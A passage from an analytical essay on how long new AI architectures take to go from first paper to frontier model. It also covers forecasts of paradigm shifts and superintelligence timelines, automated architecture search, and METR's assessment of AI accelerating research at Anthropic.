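| The same task with 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language from reference material in the input | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs, after further training | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a retailer, after further training | 62.3 | 67.5 |
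| Customer service for a telecoms company, after further training | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A developer who tested only MMLU and the shorter inputs would have seen no problem. But the experiment tested converting a finished model, which may be harder than training a hybrid from scratch. MiniMax thinks the attention heads that look things up across the whole text form early in pretraining and are hard to change later. It recommends looking at Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which use sliding windows successfully.

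Nor does the problem with Lightning Attention count against every recurrent layer. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives its update as

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $S$ is the memory, $v_t$ and $k_t$ are the current value and key, and $\gamma$ is a decay rate that is fixed for each head. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, less than 1 per cent of a stored value remains after 500 tokens, however important it is. The layer also lacks the erase step and adjustable decay of Gated DeltaNet and Moonshot's version. This might explain why Moonshot succeeded where MiniMax struggled, but nobody has published a comparison of the two layers at that scale.

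Sun also argued that saving computation was the only reason to use more efficient attention, since a developer who wanted a model to learn more from each token would try something else. Six months later, Olmo Hybrid gave good evidence that some recurrent layers do help a model learn from less data.

In *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), tscholak, whose own team was building hybrids, wrote that MiniMax's decision had briefly convinced many people online that efficient attention was dead, though MiniMax hadn't said so. In May 2026, seven months after releasing M2, MiniMax returned to efficient attention by a different method, showing a sparse attention mechanism for its next model, M3. For inputs of a million tokens, the mechanism made reading 9.7 times faster and writing 15.6 times faster, according to MiniMax's figures in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026). M3 has since come out, and in *K2-Horizon*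 (2026) it leads the open-weight models on a test of avoiding false answers.

### How long the testing should take

The estimate below starts when a paper describes a new backbone and reports results on toy tasks and a small language model. In the shortest case, the inventors release fast code at once, a large developer starts testing that day, the design needs no fixes, and the developer can use it in its next flagship without waiting. In the typical case, the code is slow, the design needs one major revision, and the developer releases a flagship once a year, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 and K3. If the design is ready at a random point in that cycle, the wait for the next flagship averages six months.

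| Step | Shortest, in months | Typical, in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code | 0 | 6 | Mamba came with fast code; the typical figure is a guess |
| Revising the design | 0 | 6 | The time from parallel DeltaNet to Gated DeltaNet |
| Small models and tuning | 1 | 4 | Runs take hours or days; the typical case allows several rounds |
| Controlled comparison | 1 | 3 | Two weeks of training plus evaluation; the typical case allows a failed run |
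| Total to controlled comparison | 2 | 19 | |
| Waiting for the next flagship | 0 | 6 | Half of a one-year cycle |
| Preparing and pretraining the frontier model | 4 | 5 | One or two months of preparation and about three of training |
| Further training and evaluation | 2 | 3 | A guess, since developers rarely publish this |
| Total to evaluated frontier model | 8 | 33 | |

These totals are rough but consistent with the few known cases. Without the six months for fast code, the typical path takes 13 months to a controlled comparison and 27 to a frontier model. DeltaNet reached those stages 16 and 25 months after its parallel algorithm appeared. The shortest path matches the eight months between Mamba's proposal and Jamba 1.5 Large, although that model was smaller than the largest models of its time.

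The typical figure assumes that the frontier run succeeds. If it exposes a serious flaw, the developer has to revise the design and repeat everything after that, which takes another 27 months. With a one-in-four chance of failure each time, the expected delay is

$$27 \times \frac{0.25}{1-0.25} = 9\ \text{months}$$

That would raise the average from 33 months to 42. The one-in-four figure is an assumption, and a developer might fix a minor flaw without starting again. The estimate also leaves out designs that everyone abandons and the years in which a good design attracts no interest. DeltaNet, for example, waited 40 months for fast code rather than six.

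Some of the work can happen in parallel. Developers can train small models of different sizes, try different settings and run both sides of a controlled comparison at the same time. Engineers can write the serving software and build the reinforcement learning tasks during pretraining, so the table lists no separate time for serving. A developer in a hurry could also start the frontier run before the controlled comparison finishes, at the risk of wasting that run.

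Other steps must happen in order. Large tests need fast code, and further training needs a pretrained model. Within a training run, each update to the weights depends on the one before, so adding chips shortens the run only up to a point. In the typical case, 18 of the 33 months go to writing code, revising the design or waiting for the next flagship. Extra chips would barely reduce that time, though automating some of the programming might.

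## How soon a new paradigm could go from first paper to AGI

The typical 33 months from paper to evaluated frontier model apply to a new backbone that still learns by predicting the next token. A new paradigm would probably take longer, because its inventors would also need new training data and new ways to measure progress. Even a successful frontier run might fall well short of AGI. The 33 months also leave out the time before someone has the idea. Published estimates of the delay differ a lot, partly because forecasters measure it from different starting points.

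### A rule of thumb for the wait

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait for the idea with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In this case, what has lasted is the period since the last breakthrough as big as the transformer. Suppose it began $T$ years ago, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere between that breakthrough and the next one. The chance that less than a quarter of the period has passed is then a quarter, and the same goes for any other share. The wait will exceed $t$ more years only if the $T$ years so far are less than $T/(T+t)$ of the whole, so

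$$P(\text{wait longer than } t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, which gives a median wait of nine years for a successor and a 25 per cent chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for a breakthrough of that size is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within about five.

Many people who expect language models to reach AGI also think it will take roughly three to five years. Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume AGI is indefinitely far away. He answers the objection that ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones by arguing that fields usually gain enough researchers to make up for it. AI has gained researchers exceptionally fast, so he expects the wait to be shorter than the rule predicts.

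However, this is only the wait for an idea. If testing and developing it takes another $L$ years, the chance of AGI within $H$ years (for $H$ greater than $L$) is

$$P(\text{AGI within } H) = \frac{H-L}{T+H-L}$$

| Horizon, with $T$ = 9 | No testing time | 33 months | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 years | 53% | 45% | 36% |
| 20 years | 69% | 66% | 63% |

The time needed to test a new paradigm matters most to people who expect AGI soon. Over 20 years it hardly changes the forecast, because most of the uncertainty is about when somebody will come up with the paradigm.

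The only fact about AI the rule uses is a start date, which depends on how big a breakthrough one thinks is missing. The last landmark on Alexander's list is models that reason in writing, from 2024. If AGI needs only one more advance of that size, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of reaching it within eight months. If it needs one as big as the neural network itself, which dates from the 1950s, the chance doesn't reach 25 per cent for more than 20 years.

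Alexander's list also shows how imprecise the rule's forecasts are. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, the rule would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985, but Alexander dates that landmark to 2010. In 2014 it would have given even odds by 2018, and the transformer came in 2017. Neither case refutes the rule, which in 1976 would have given a 21 per cent chance of waiting at least 34 years. Today it gives a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81 years. If the idea still hasn't arrived in 2035, the median wait will have grown to 18 years.

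The calculation may also be wrong to assume that one discovery is enough. Today's systems needed more than the transformer, since Alexander's list has two later entries, training on human feedback and written reasoning. Suppose AGI needs two discoveries as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once and independently. The chance of having both within ten years is 28 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for one. With five years of testing, the chance of having both falls to 13 per cent. But the calculation could also be too pessimistic, because the right idea may already be in a paper that few people have read, which would leave only the development time.

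### What the existing computers would save

Alexander expects that development time to be short because AI companies have "already scaled up". He says that if somebody invents the new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

He makes a further argument that doesn't rely on Lindy's law. If language models stop improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the alternatives they already know about, and then he expects one of them to work and progress to continue from where it left off. On this view, extrapolating from today's language models is a good way to forecast AI even if they never reach AGI.

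The history of the looped transformer gives this some support, since developers left it alone for years and adopted it when they had a use for it. But a few months is very optimistic. Even a new backbone takes about eight months in the shortest case, when the code is ready and nothing goes wrong. Many alternatives to language models are much less ready. The main large test of LeCun's approach, for example, used a model with 1.2 billion parameters that has never been tested on conversation or programming.

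A company that already has computers doesn't have to wait for them to be built before trying a new paradigm. It still has to decide which of a dozen unproven ideas to use them on, and the computers may not suit the idea it chooses.

### The seven-year argument

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1 per cent. Bouchard's definition is stricter than the one used here, as it requires AGI to at least match people in reliability, creativity, adaptability and the amount of data it needs to learn. Bouchard thought language models would never reach AGI, but that some later paradigm eventually would. Even if someone discovered that paradigm soon, Bouchard thought it "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to working AGI within seven years.

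Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn as the brain does, replied with the example of language models. In 2018 only a paper or two had covered the modern kind, and the best AI systems couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on these models, researchers had posted some 40,000 papers about them, and the models could handle doctoral exams and unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who heard this forecast in 2018 would also have called it extremely unlikely. Byrnes added that a new paradigm could move even faster, because it would start with far more computing power, better software and many more experts in running large computations.

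Bouchard answered that the example fails whether or not language models are a path to AGI. If they are, seven years weren't enough, because the models of 2025 weren't AGI. People who expected AGI soon thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to 14 years. If language models aren't a path to AGI, their history shows that a paradigm can make a lot of progress in seven years, but not that it can reach AGI in that time.

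This is a good answer to anyone who treats language models as proof that seven years is enough. It still holds up, because the transformer will have taken about 11 years from its first paper if Legg's forecast of Minimal AGI by 2028 comes true. But Byrnes hadn't claimed a proof. He accepted that a paradigm might well take longer than seven years, but said Bouchard had given no evidence for the stronger claim that the chance of it taking seven years or less is tiny, perhaps under 10 per cent. His own starting point was about 50–50, since some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

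Bouchard agreed that the claim rested on intuition and offered other comparisons, such as the about four decades between the publication of backpropagation and AlexNet. Funding was another obstacle. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had said that money for fundamental AI research was hard to get, so whoever wrote the crucial paper might now be working on something else.

Bouchard later added what seemed a better comparison, using forecasts by researchers who have their own plans for reaching AGI. In 2024 LeCun said that his plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which is at least 12 years from his 2022 paper. Sutton, who also published a research plan in 2022, gave a 25 per cent chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, eight years later. Bouchard regarded both figures as ambitious goals, so the true times would probably be longer.

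LeCun's forecast does support a long delay, but Sutton's 25 per cent chance within eight years is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's "extremely unlikely" within seven, unless one discounts Sutton's forecast heavily or thinks AGI would still take years to build once intelligence is understood. Byrnes also pointed out that inventors can be too pessimistic about their own work. Wilbur Wright once guessed that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later.

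By the end, Byrnes and Bouchard disagreed much less than it had seemed. Byrnes agreed that a line of research takes far longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence. His objection was about the time after the last obscure paper, when the work becomes impressive enough for people to notice. The right paradigm could already be ten years old, so even a long delay from conception wouldn't show that AGI is far off. He said he wouldn't have replied if the stated chance had been under 20 per cent instead of under 0.1 per cent. Bouchard explained that the 0.1 per cent was for AGI by 2032 overall. He called the narrower claim very unlikely but declined to put a number on it.

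History doesn't justify much confidence about whether a new paradigm could reach AGI within seven years of conception. Of the six designs in the historical comparison that reached wide use, three did so within seven years, but wide use is a far lower bar than AGI, and the count leaves out designs that failed. A probability well below 50 per cent therefore seems reasonable, but nobody has the evidence to justify one as low as 0.1 per cent.

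### A brain-like paradigm

Byrnes's own view is much more radical than his seven-year example. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never reach AGI, but that a paradigm that learns in a way similar to the brain will. Once that paradigm does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. That is between zero and two years of calendar time, since a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years.

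For comparison, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes 330,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Together they would do about 1.6 million person-years of research in a month.

Byrnes reaches his low figure in several steps:

1. A fairly simple learning method can produce general intelligence. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to use much the same learning method throughout. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design invented farming, computers and rockets.
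2. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. It would therefore look unimpressive until its learning method was nearly complete.
3. Anything that could stop such a system from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. By the time it can do those things, the hard problems are behind it.
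4. Improving on a human brain would then be easy. Developers could add neurons, run the system faster, or make copies that share what they learn.
5. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

He also thinks a human-level system could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Ten H100 chips running at the speed assumed earlier would take about two months to do this.

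The fact that nobody has found such a powerful method yet doesn't prove that none exists, because a problem can be hard to solve even if the solution turns out to be simple. Byrnes admits that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they become possible, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have not resolved despite a $1 million prize.

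In 2025 Byrnes thought AGI was probably five to 25 years away. Alexander's rule gives only a 38 per cent chance that the next transformer-sized breakthrough will come in that window.

The brain shows that a better learning method exists, but that gives little support to the figure of 30 person-years. Byrnes's third step holds only if useful intellectual work requires every ingredient of superintelligence. That may be false, since people do useful work at very different levels of ability, and a new paradigm might spend years at the lower levels.

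### Weaker versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, makes this kind of objection in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to build a weak version of the new paradigm before the complete one. The weak version would need much more computation, so a large company would probably get it working first, on a large cluster. He thinks somebody would use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

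Greenblatt argues that even a simple method can take a long time to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of what matters about modern language models, but getting from the basic idea to the current models took many years of research. In July 2026 Byrnes added that the long series of improvements to language models came largely from their dependence on data and computation, and that a brain-like system wouldn't have the same problem. That is possible, but it assumes that the new paradigm will be efficient from the start.

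Go gives a rough idea of how fast a system might pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained between two and four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computation. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98 per cent of players, and Greenblatt calls 7.5 strongly superhuman. If a system gains $s$ standard deviations per tenfold increase, the climb of 5.5 multiplies the computation by

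$$10^{5.5/s}$$

This factor is about 24 if $s$ is four and 560 if $s$ is two, so Greenblatt's range of 30 to 300 is about right. A company whose first skilled system cost $1 million could easily pay for that. But he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where AI systems match the best people. If that rate applied throughout, the factor would be 38,000 and the cost $38 billion. Better methods would lower the cost, but finding them would take time.

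Greenblatt also thinks developers could combine the new paradigm with language models, or at least train it to imitate a large amount of human text, so that it becomes useful earlier and improves more gradually. Byrnes replied that imitation might get in the way. A thoughtful person who hears a claim she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. A system that copied what it heard would lose some of the benefit of working things out. He doesn't object to a system that predicts what people will say, as long as it doesn't automatically imitate what it predicts.

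Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt argued that this comparison supports his view, because the older programs already played quite well and AlphaGo's developers had vast computing power. If AI followed the same path, language models would first take over a large share of human work, and a well-funded company would then need a year or two to surpass the best people with the new paradigm.

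Another participant used evolution to argue for gradual progress. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Someone else answered that progress needn't be gradual for engineers who copy the finished product. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Whether progress would be gradual depends on whether AI researchers invent the new paradigm step by step or reverse-engineer it from the brain.

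On balance, Greenblatt's account is more plausible. Nearly every design covered so far worked poorly before it worked well, and developers have combined recurrent layers, diffusion and looping with parts of the transformer whenever they could. But those cases all come from research that builds on existing networks, and Byrnes thinks the new paradigm won't build on them.

The forecasts are also easier to reconcile when their start and end points are side by side:

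| Forecaster | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 2026 | A breakthrough as big as the transformer | 25% within 3 years, 50% within 9 |
| Bouchard | Conception of the paradigm | AGI | Very unlikely to be 7 years or less |
| Byrnes | 2025 | AGI | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Byrnes | First impressive results | Superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Greenblatt | A large system that automates much of AI research | Superintelligence trained on a gaming chip | More than 1 year |

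Bouchard and Byrnes could both be right, because a paradigm could spend 15 years in obscurity and then reach superintelligence within two years of its first impressive result.

### What could be checked now

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate before the new paradigm arrives, such as how much existing software would carry over. titotal, a commenter on Bouchard's post, objected that today's tools are built for today's paradigm, and that Byrnes's argument was like expecting years of work on Google's search engine to speed up language models. Byrnes replied that work on cloud computing before 2015 later helped deep learning, and that scientists already use JAX, a Google software library for machine learning, for calculations unrelated to neural networks. Bouchard accepted this for general tools but doubted it for tools made specifically for deep learning.

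How soon a new paradigm could lead to AGI probably depends on how different it is. Text diffusion and V-JEPA 2 use transformers, so their developers can reuse a lot of existing work. DeltaNet departed much less from the usual approach, yet an efficient way to train it took 40 months to appear. Researchers could estimate the time better by recording how much of their software they have to rewrite for each unusual design than by arguing from Google search.

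Chips raise a similar question, but the estimates are much further apart. Bouchard cites a common figure of $10^{18}$ operations per second for the human brain, but stresses that nobody knows the true number. Learning at that rate for 30 years would take about $10^{27}$ operations, or nine months on 100,000 H100 chips. Byrnes's $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations would take the same chips about eight minutes, if they could divide the work perfectly. If the high figure is right, only a few companies could train even one such system, which makes Alexander's point about existing computers crucial. Big clusters would hardly matter if the low figure is right, because thousands of groups could train a system without them.

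Neuroscience may narrow that range, but it can't settle how much computation an artificial system needs, since engineers might find a more efficient method than the brain's or have to use a less efficient one. Small experiments could be more informative about whether existing data would help. Researchers could take a system that learns by exploring, give one copy a large amount of human text to imitate, and see whether it learns new things faster or slower than a copy without the text. If imitation helps, as Greenblatt expects, a new paradigm could start with the data companies have already collected. But nobody has a brain-like system to test, so the result might not apply to one.

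The funding problem is the easiest to check, and it seems less serious than it did in 2025. LeCun and Tworek have since founded companies to pursue alternatives to current language models. But an unknown researcher with a stranger idea may still have trouble paying for a test large enough to convince anyone.

Byrnes's claim about the final stage is much harder to test in advance. He expects the new paradigm to look like a minor research topic until two years or less before superintelligence, so he would predict no impressive results today whether the paradigm is decades away or almost finished.

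## Whether AI systems will shorten the search and the testing

Most estimates of how long a new design takes are based on the pace of human research. AI systems now do part of that research, and they could help by finding good designs sooner or by testing them sooner. A program that proposes a thousand designs a day achieves little if each serious test still takes months, and faster testing helps only if there are designs worth testing.

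### Search before language models

Automated architecture search is older than the transformer. It usually works as a loop:

1. A program proposes a design, often by changing an existing one.
2. It trains a small model with that design.
3. It scores the model on loss or accuracy.
4. It keeps the best designs, varies them and starts again.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google made the approach famous in 2016. They used reinforcement learning to train one network to write descriptions of other networks that would score well. The search trained 12,800 image classifiers on up to 800 graphics chips at a time, and the best was about as accurate as the best human designs. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks. Much of the success had come from the people who chose which parts the program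 could combine.

Google's Evolved Transformer, from the same year, came from a search that started with the ordinary transformer and gave more training time to promising variants. Its early advantage disappeared in Tay and colleagues' larger models. Primer, a 2021 Google design, came from a search over more basic operations. Most of its gain came from two small changes. One squares the positive numbers in the feed-forward network after setting the negative ones to zero, so that −1, 0.5 and 2 become 0, 0.25 and 4. The other adds a short convolution after the queries, keys and values. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed about a third of the training computation to match a transformer.

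### Language models as designers

In July 2025 Yixiu Liu, Yang Nan and colleagues described a system called ASI-Arch in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Its language models write new code instead of combining parts from a fixed list. One agent studies earlier results and about 100 research papers, then proposes and programs a change. Another trains the model and fixes bugs, and a third analyses the result. Starting from DeltaNet, the system ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 hours of chip time, which 100 chips could finish in just over eight days. The first models had about 20 million parameters, and the system retrained promising designs at about 340 million. The team counted 106 of them as state of the art among recurrent designs.

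The title's comparison to AlphaGo overstates the result. AlphaGo beat a world champion, while ASI-Arch's best designs narrowly beat Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet at a size thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. Part of each design's score was a rating by a language model. The team also reported a "scaling law" for discovery, but it shows only that the number of successful designs rose steadily with computing time, not that the designs kept getting better. The team did not write fast chip code for the new designs, so their speed in practice is unknown.

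Luck is a bigger problem for a search than for a single test. In Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. With that much noise, the best of 1,773 equally good designs would appear to beat the average by about 0.7 points. Retraining the finalists removes most of this error, but it can't recover a good design that the small test rejected.

A search could look for designs that improve with scale by training each one at three sizes, with ten times more computation at each step. Each design would then take 111 times as much computation as its smallest run, so the budget for testing 1,773 designs at the smallest size would cover only 16. Automated search is therefore best at finding changes that already help in tiny models.

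Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a similar loop to improve any program whose results a computer can score. It sped up one piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. This affected a frontier model, but it changed how chips carry out the calculation without changing the model's architecture.

More recent agents have produced similarly modest gains in model design. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits a small language model's training code, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss falls. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a larger model, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, though many of them adjusted settings rather than the architecture. The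 best recurrent design from ASI-Evolve, a 2026 successor to ASI-Arch, beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from recent human-designed improvements.

No developer has publicly described a frontier run whose backbone was designed by automated search, but frontier runs have used individual parts that a search found. Nvidia used Primer's squared activation in Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, a run of about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, close to the largest of that year. An automated search at Google found another function, Swish, in 2017, though people had already proposed the same function in 2016. Swish multiplies each number $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and DeepSeek V3 and many other models use it.

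### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about research speed comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR takes no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

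The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

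Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful for judging how quickly the company can test a new architecture.

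The estimate measures how fast benchmark scores rise on well-specified tasks, not how fast Anthropic finds or tests architectures. Bot Mutiny notes that METR gave no separate figures for the stages of model training. Better data or more reinforcement learning could make scores rise twice as fast without any change to the backbone.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company sees or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. It didn't say which future models it meant or how much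 acceleration it expected from them.

Anthropic may have been close to the threshold for months. In August it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, but according to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

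### Faster researchers, the same computers

O'Shei (2026) gives the main objection to extrapolating from this in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. A team with AI help can write code and fix failures in hours instead of days, but it still needs time on a cluster to find out whether an idea works. Suppose researchers' work takes a share $r$ of a project and training runs take the rest. If the researchers' part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

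$$\frac{1}{(1-r) + r/k}$$

With $r$ at 40 per cent and $k$ at 10, the overall speedup is $1/(0.6+0.04)$, or about 1.6. Even if the researchers were infinitely fast, it would be only 1.67.

The same arithmetic applies to the typical 33 months from a paper to an evaluated frontier model. Writing fast code and revising the design take 12 of those months, so if AI made that work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 22 months. A developer that released flagships every six months instead of every year would save another three months. The shortest path takes eight months and includes much less human work for AI to speed up.

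*AI 2027* describes a more extreme case, in which AI researchers do 1.6 million person-years of work in a month. But a member of the team behind the scenario pointed out that so many copies working in parallel would partly duplicate each other's efforts, and might achieve only what 100 people could do in about 250 years. They would still have only a month's worth of computing for experiments.

Cotra (2026) accepts that experiments need computation and turns the argument around in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If progress has doubled despite that limit, AI must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from better methods rather than larger training runs. If only the methods improve faster, by a factor $m$, total progress doubles when

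$$(1-s) + sm = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

With $s$ between a half and two-thirds, $m$ is between 3 and 2.5, which matches Cotra's estimate. Cotra then assumes that research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that progress in methods grows as the square root of labour, and tripling the pace would take nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly ten.

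Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, but self-reports are weak evidence. When an earlier survey suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how Anthropic had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI*, also earlier, estimated that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast but that overall progress was only about 1.15 times as fast.

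Cotra's model is more optimistic than the 40/60 example because it lets extra thought substitute for computation. The difference is small for modest speed-ups and very large for big ones:

| Researchers' speed-up | Project speed-up if the experiments stay the same | Speed-up if thought can substitute for computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

The last column assumes that progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.4 and computation to the power 0.6.

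A company can also give its faster researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to do this. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli reads its report as leaving open faster growth in research computation. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computation to the power 0.45. If both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 per cent of the gain. Applied to METR's 80 per cent, this split attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to extra computation.

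Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research computation grew, so the split is hypothetical. It also assumes that extra chips don't become more expensive as the company uses more of them, which makes the computing share look larger than it may have been. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the increase. The split matters more for forecasting, because acceleration that depends on extra chips would slow when the company couldn't get more.

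### Getting more out of each experiment

How much computation AI can save by thinking depends partly on how well it chooses experiments. When the Google team tested over 40 transformer modifications in 2021, only about five gave a meaningful improvement. If an AI system could have ruled out half of the failures in advance, finding the same five would have taken about 23 tests instead of 40. There is some evidence that this is possible. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. On a set of ideas about language processing, it was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for human experts. Models of the time without this training did no better than guessing on a larger test set.

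AI could also help researchers learn more from small runs by spotting early signs of trouble and fitting scaling laws like the ones that accurately predicted Olmo Hybrid's loss. But better analysis can't reveal what a small run doesn't contain. HybridNorm's training collapsed only in the larger models, so a team relying on the smaller ones would have had to know which warning signs to look for.

The evidence that AI systems can make code faster is stronger. DeltaNet went 40 months without an efficient training algorithm, and AI systems now handle this kind of problem well because a computer can check both the answer and the speed. Google says that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising such code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But the saving is limited once a design runs efficiently. Making one piece of Gemini's code 23 per cent faster cut total training time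 by only 1 per cent, because that piece took up about 5 per cent of it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding is hard to reconcile with a strict limit like the one in the 40/60 example. But the employees METR interviewed did feel a limit. One said that only ideas and computation still held them up, and code no longer did, according to *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post. When coding no longer causes delays, ideas and computation become more important.

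The limit probably matters more for architectures than for AI research in general. A developer can test a new data filter or reinforcement learning task on an existing model, but usually has to pretrain a new backbone from scratch at several sizes. AI could plausibly cut the typical 33 months by a third or a half, mostly by removing delays before the largest run. A tenfold cut would leave about three months, which is roughly how long it takes to pretrain a frontier model alone.

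### Helpful tools or inventors

AI may be able to improve an existing design without being able to come up with a new paradigm. Byrnes expects language models to help people find the paradigm he has in mind, but only in the way earlier tools did. He compares them with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and with the editors programmers use to write code. On this view, a doubling of progress at Anthropic is weak evidence of when the new paradigm will arrive, because the company is getting faster at a different kind of work.

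The automated searches so far support Byrnes more than they contradict him. They have found variations on DeltaNet and the transformer, and people chose the starting design, objective and test. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. However, Bot Mutiny reports that researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

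But in mathematics, AI systems have already become more than tools, helping to settle long-standing open problems. A system that can find a new proof may also be able to find a new learning algorithm, and Sam Altman has made a similar bet about the next architecture. The main difference is that a computer can verify a formal proof step by step, while a learning algorithm that works on toy problems may still fail in a large model. A search also needs some signal that it is getting closer. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would look unimpressive until it was nearly complete, an automated search would get very little of that signal.

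In a discussion of *AI 2027* with Byrnes, another participant suggested that whether AI shortens the search and the testing depends on how it does the research. Today's researchers mostly try many changes with little theory to guide them. An AI system that only did this faster would soon reach diminishing returns, but one that could recognise a dead end and change its whole approach might need far fewer experiments.

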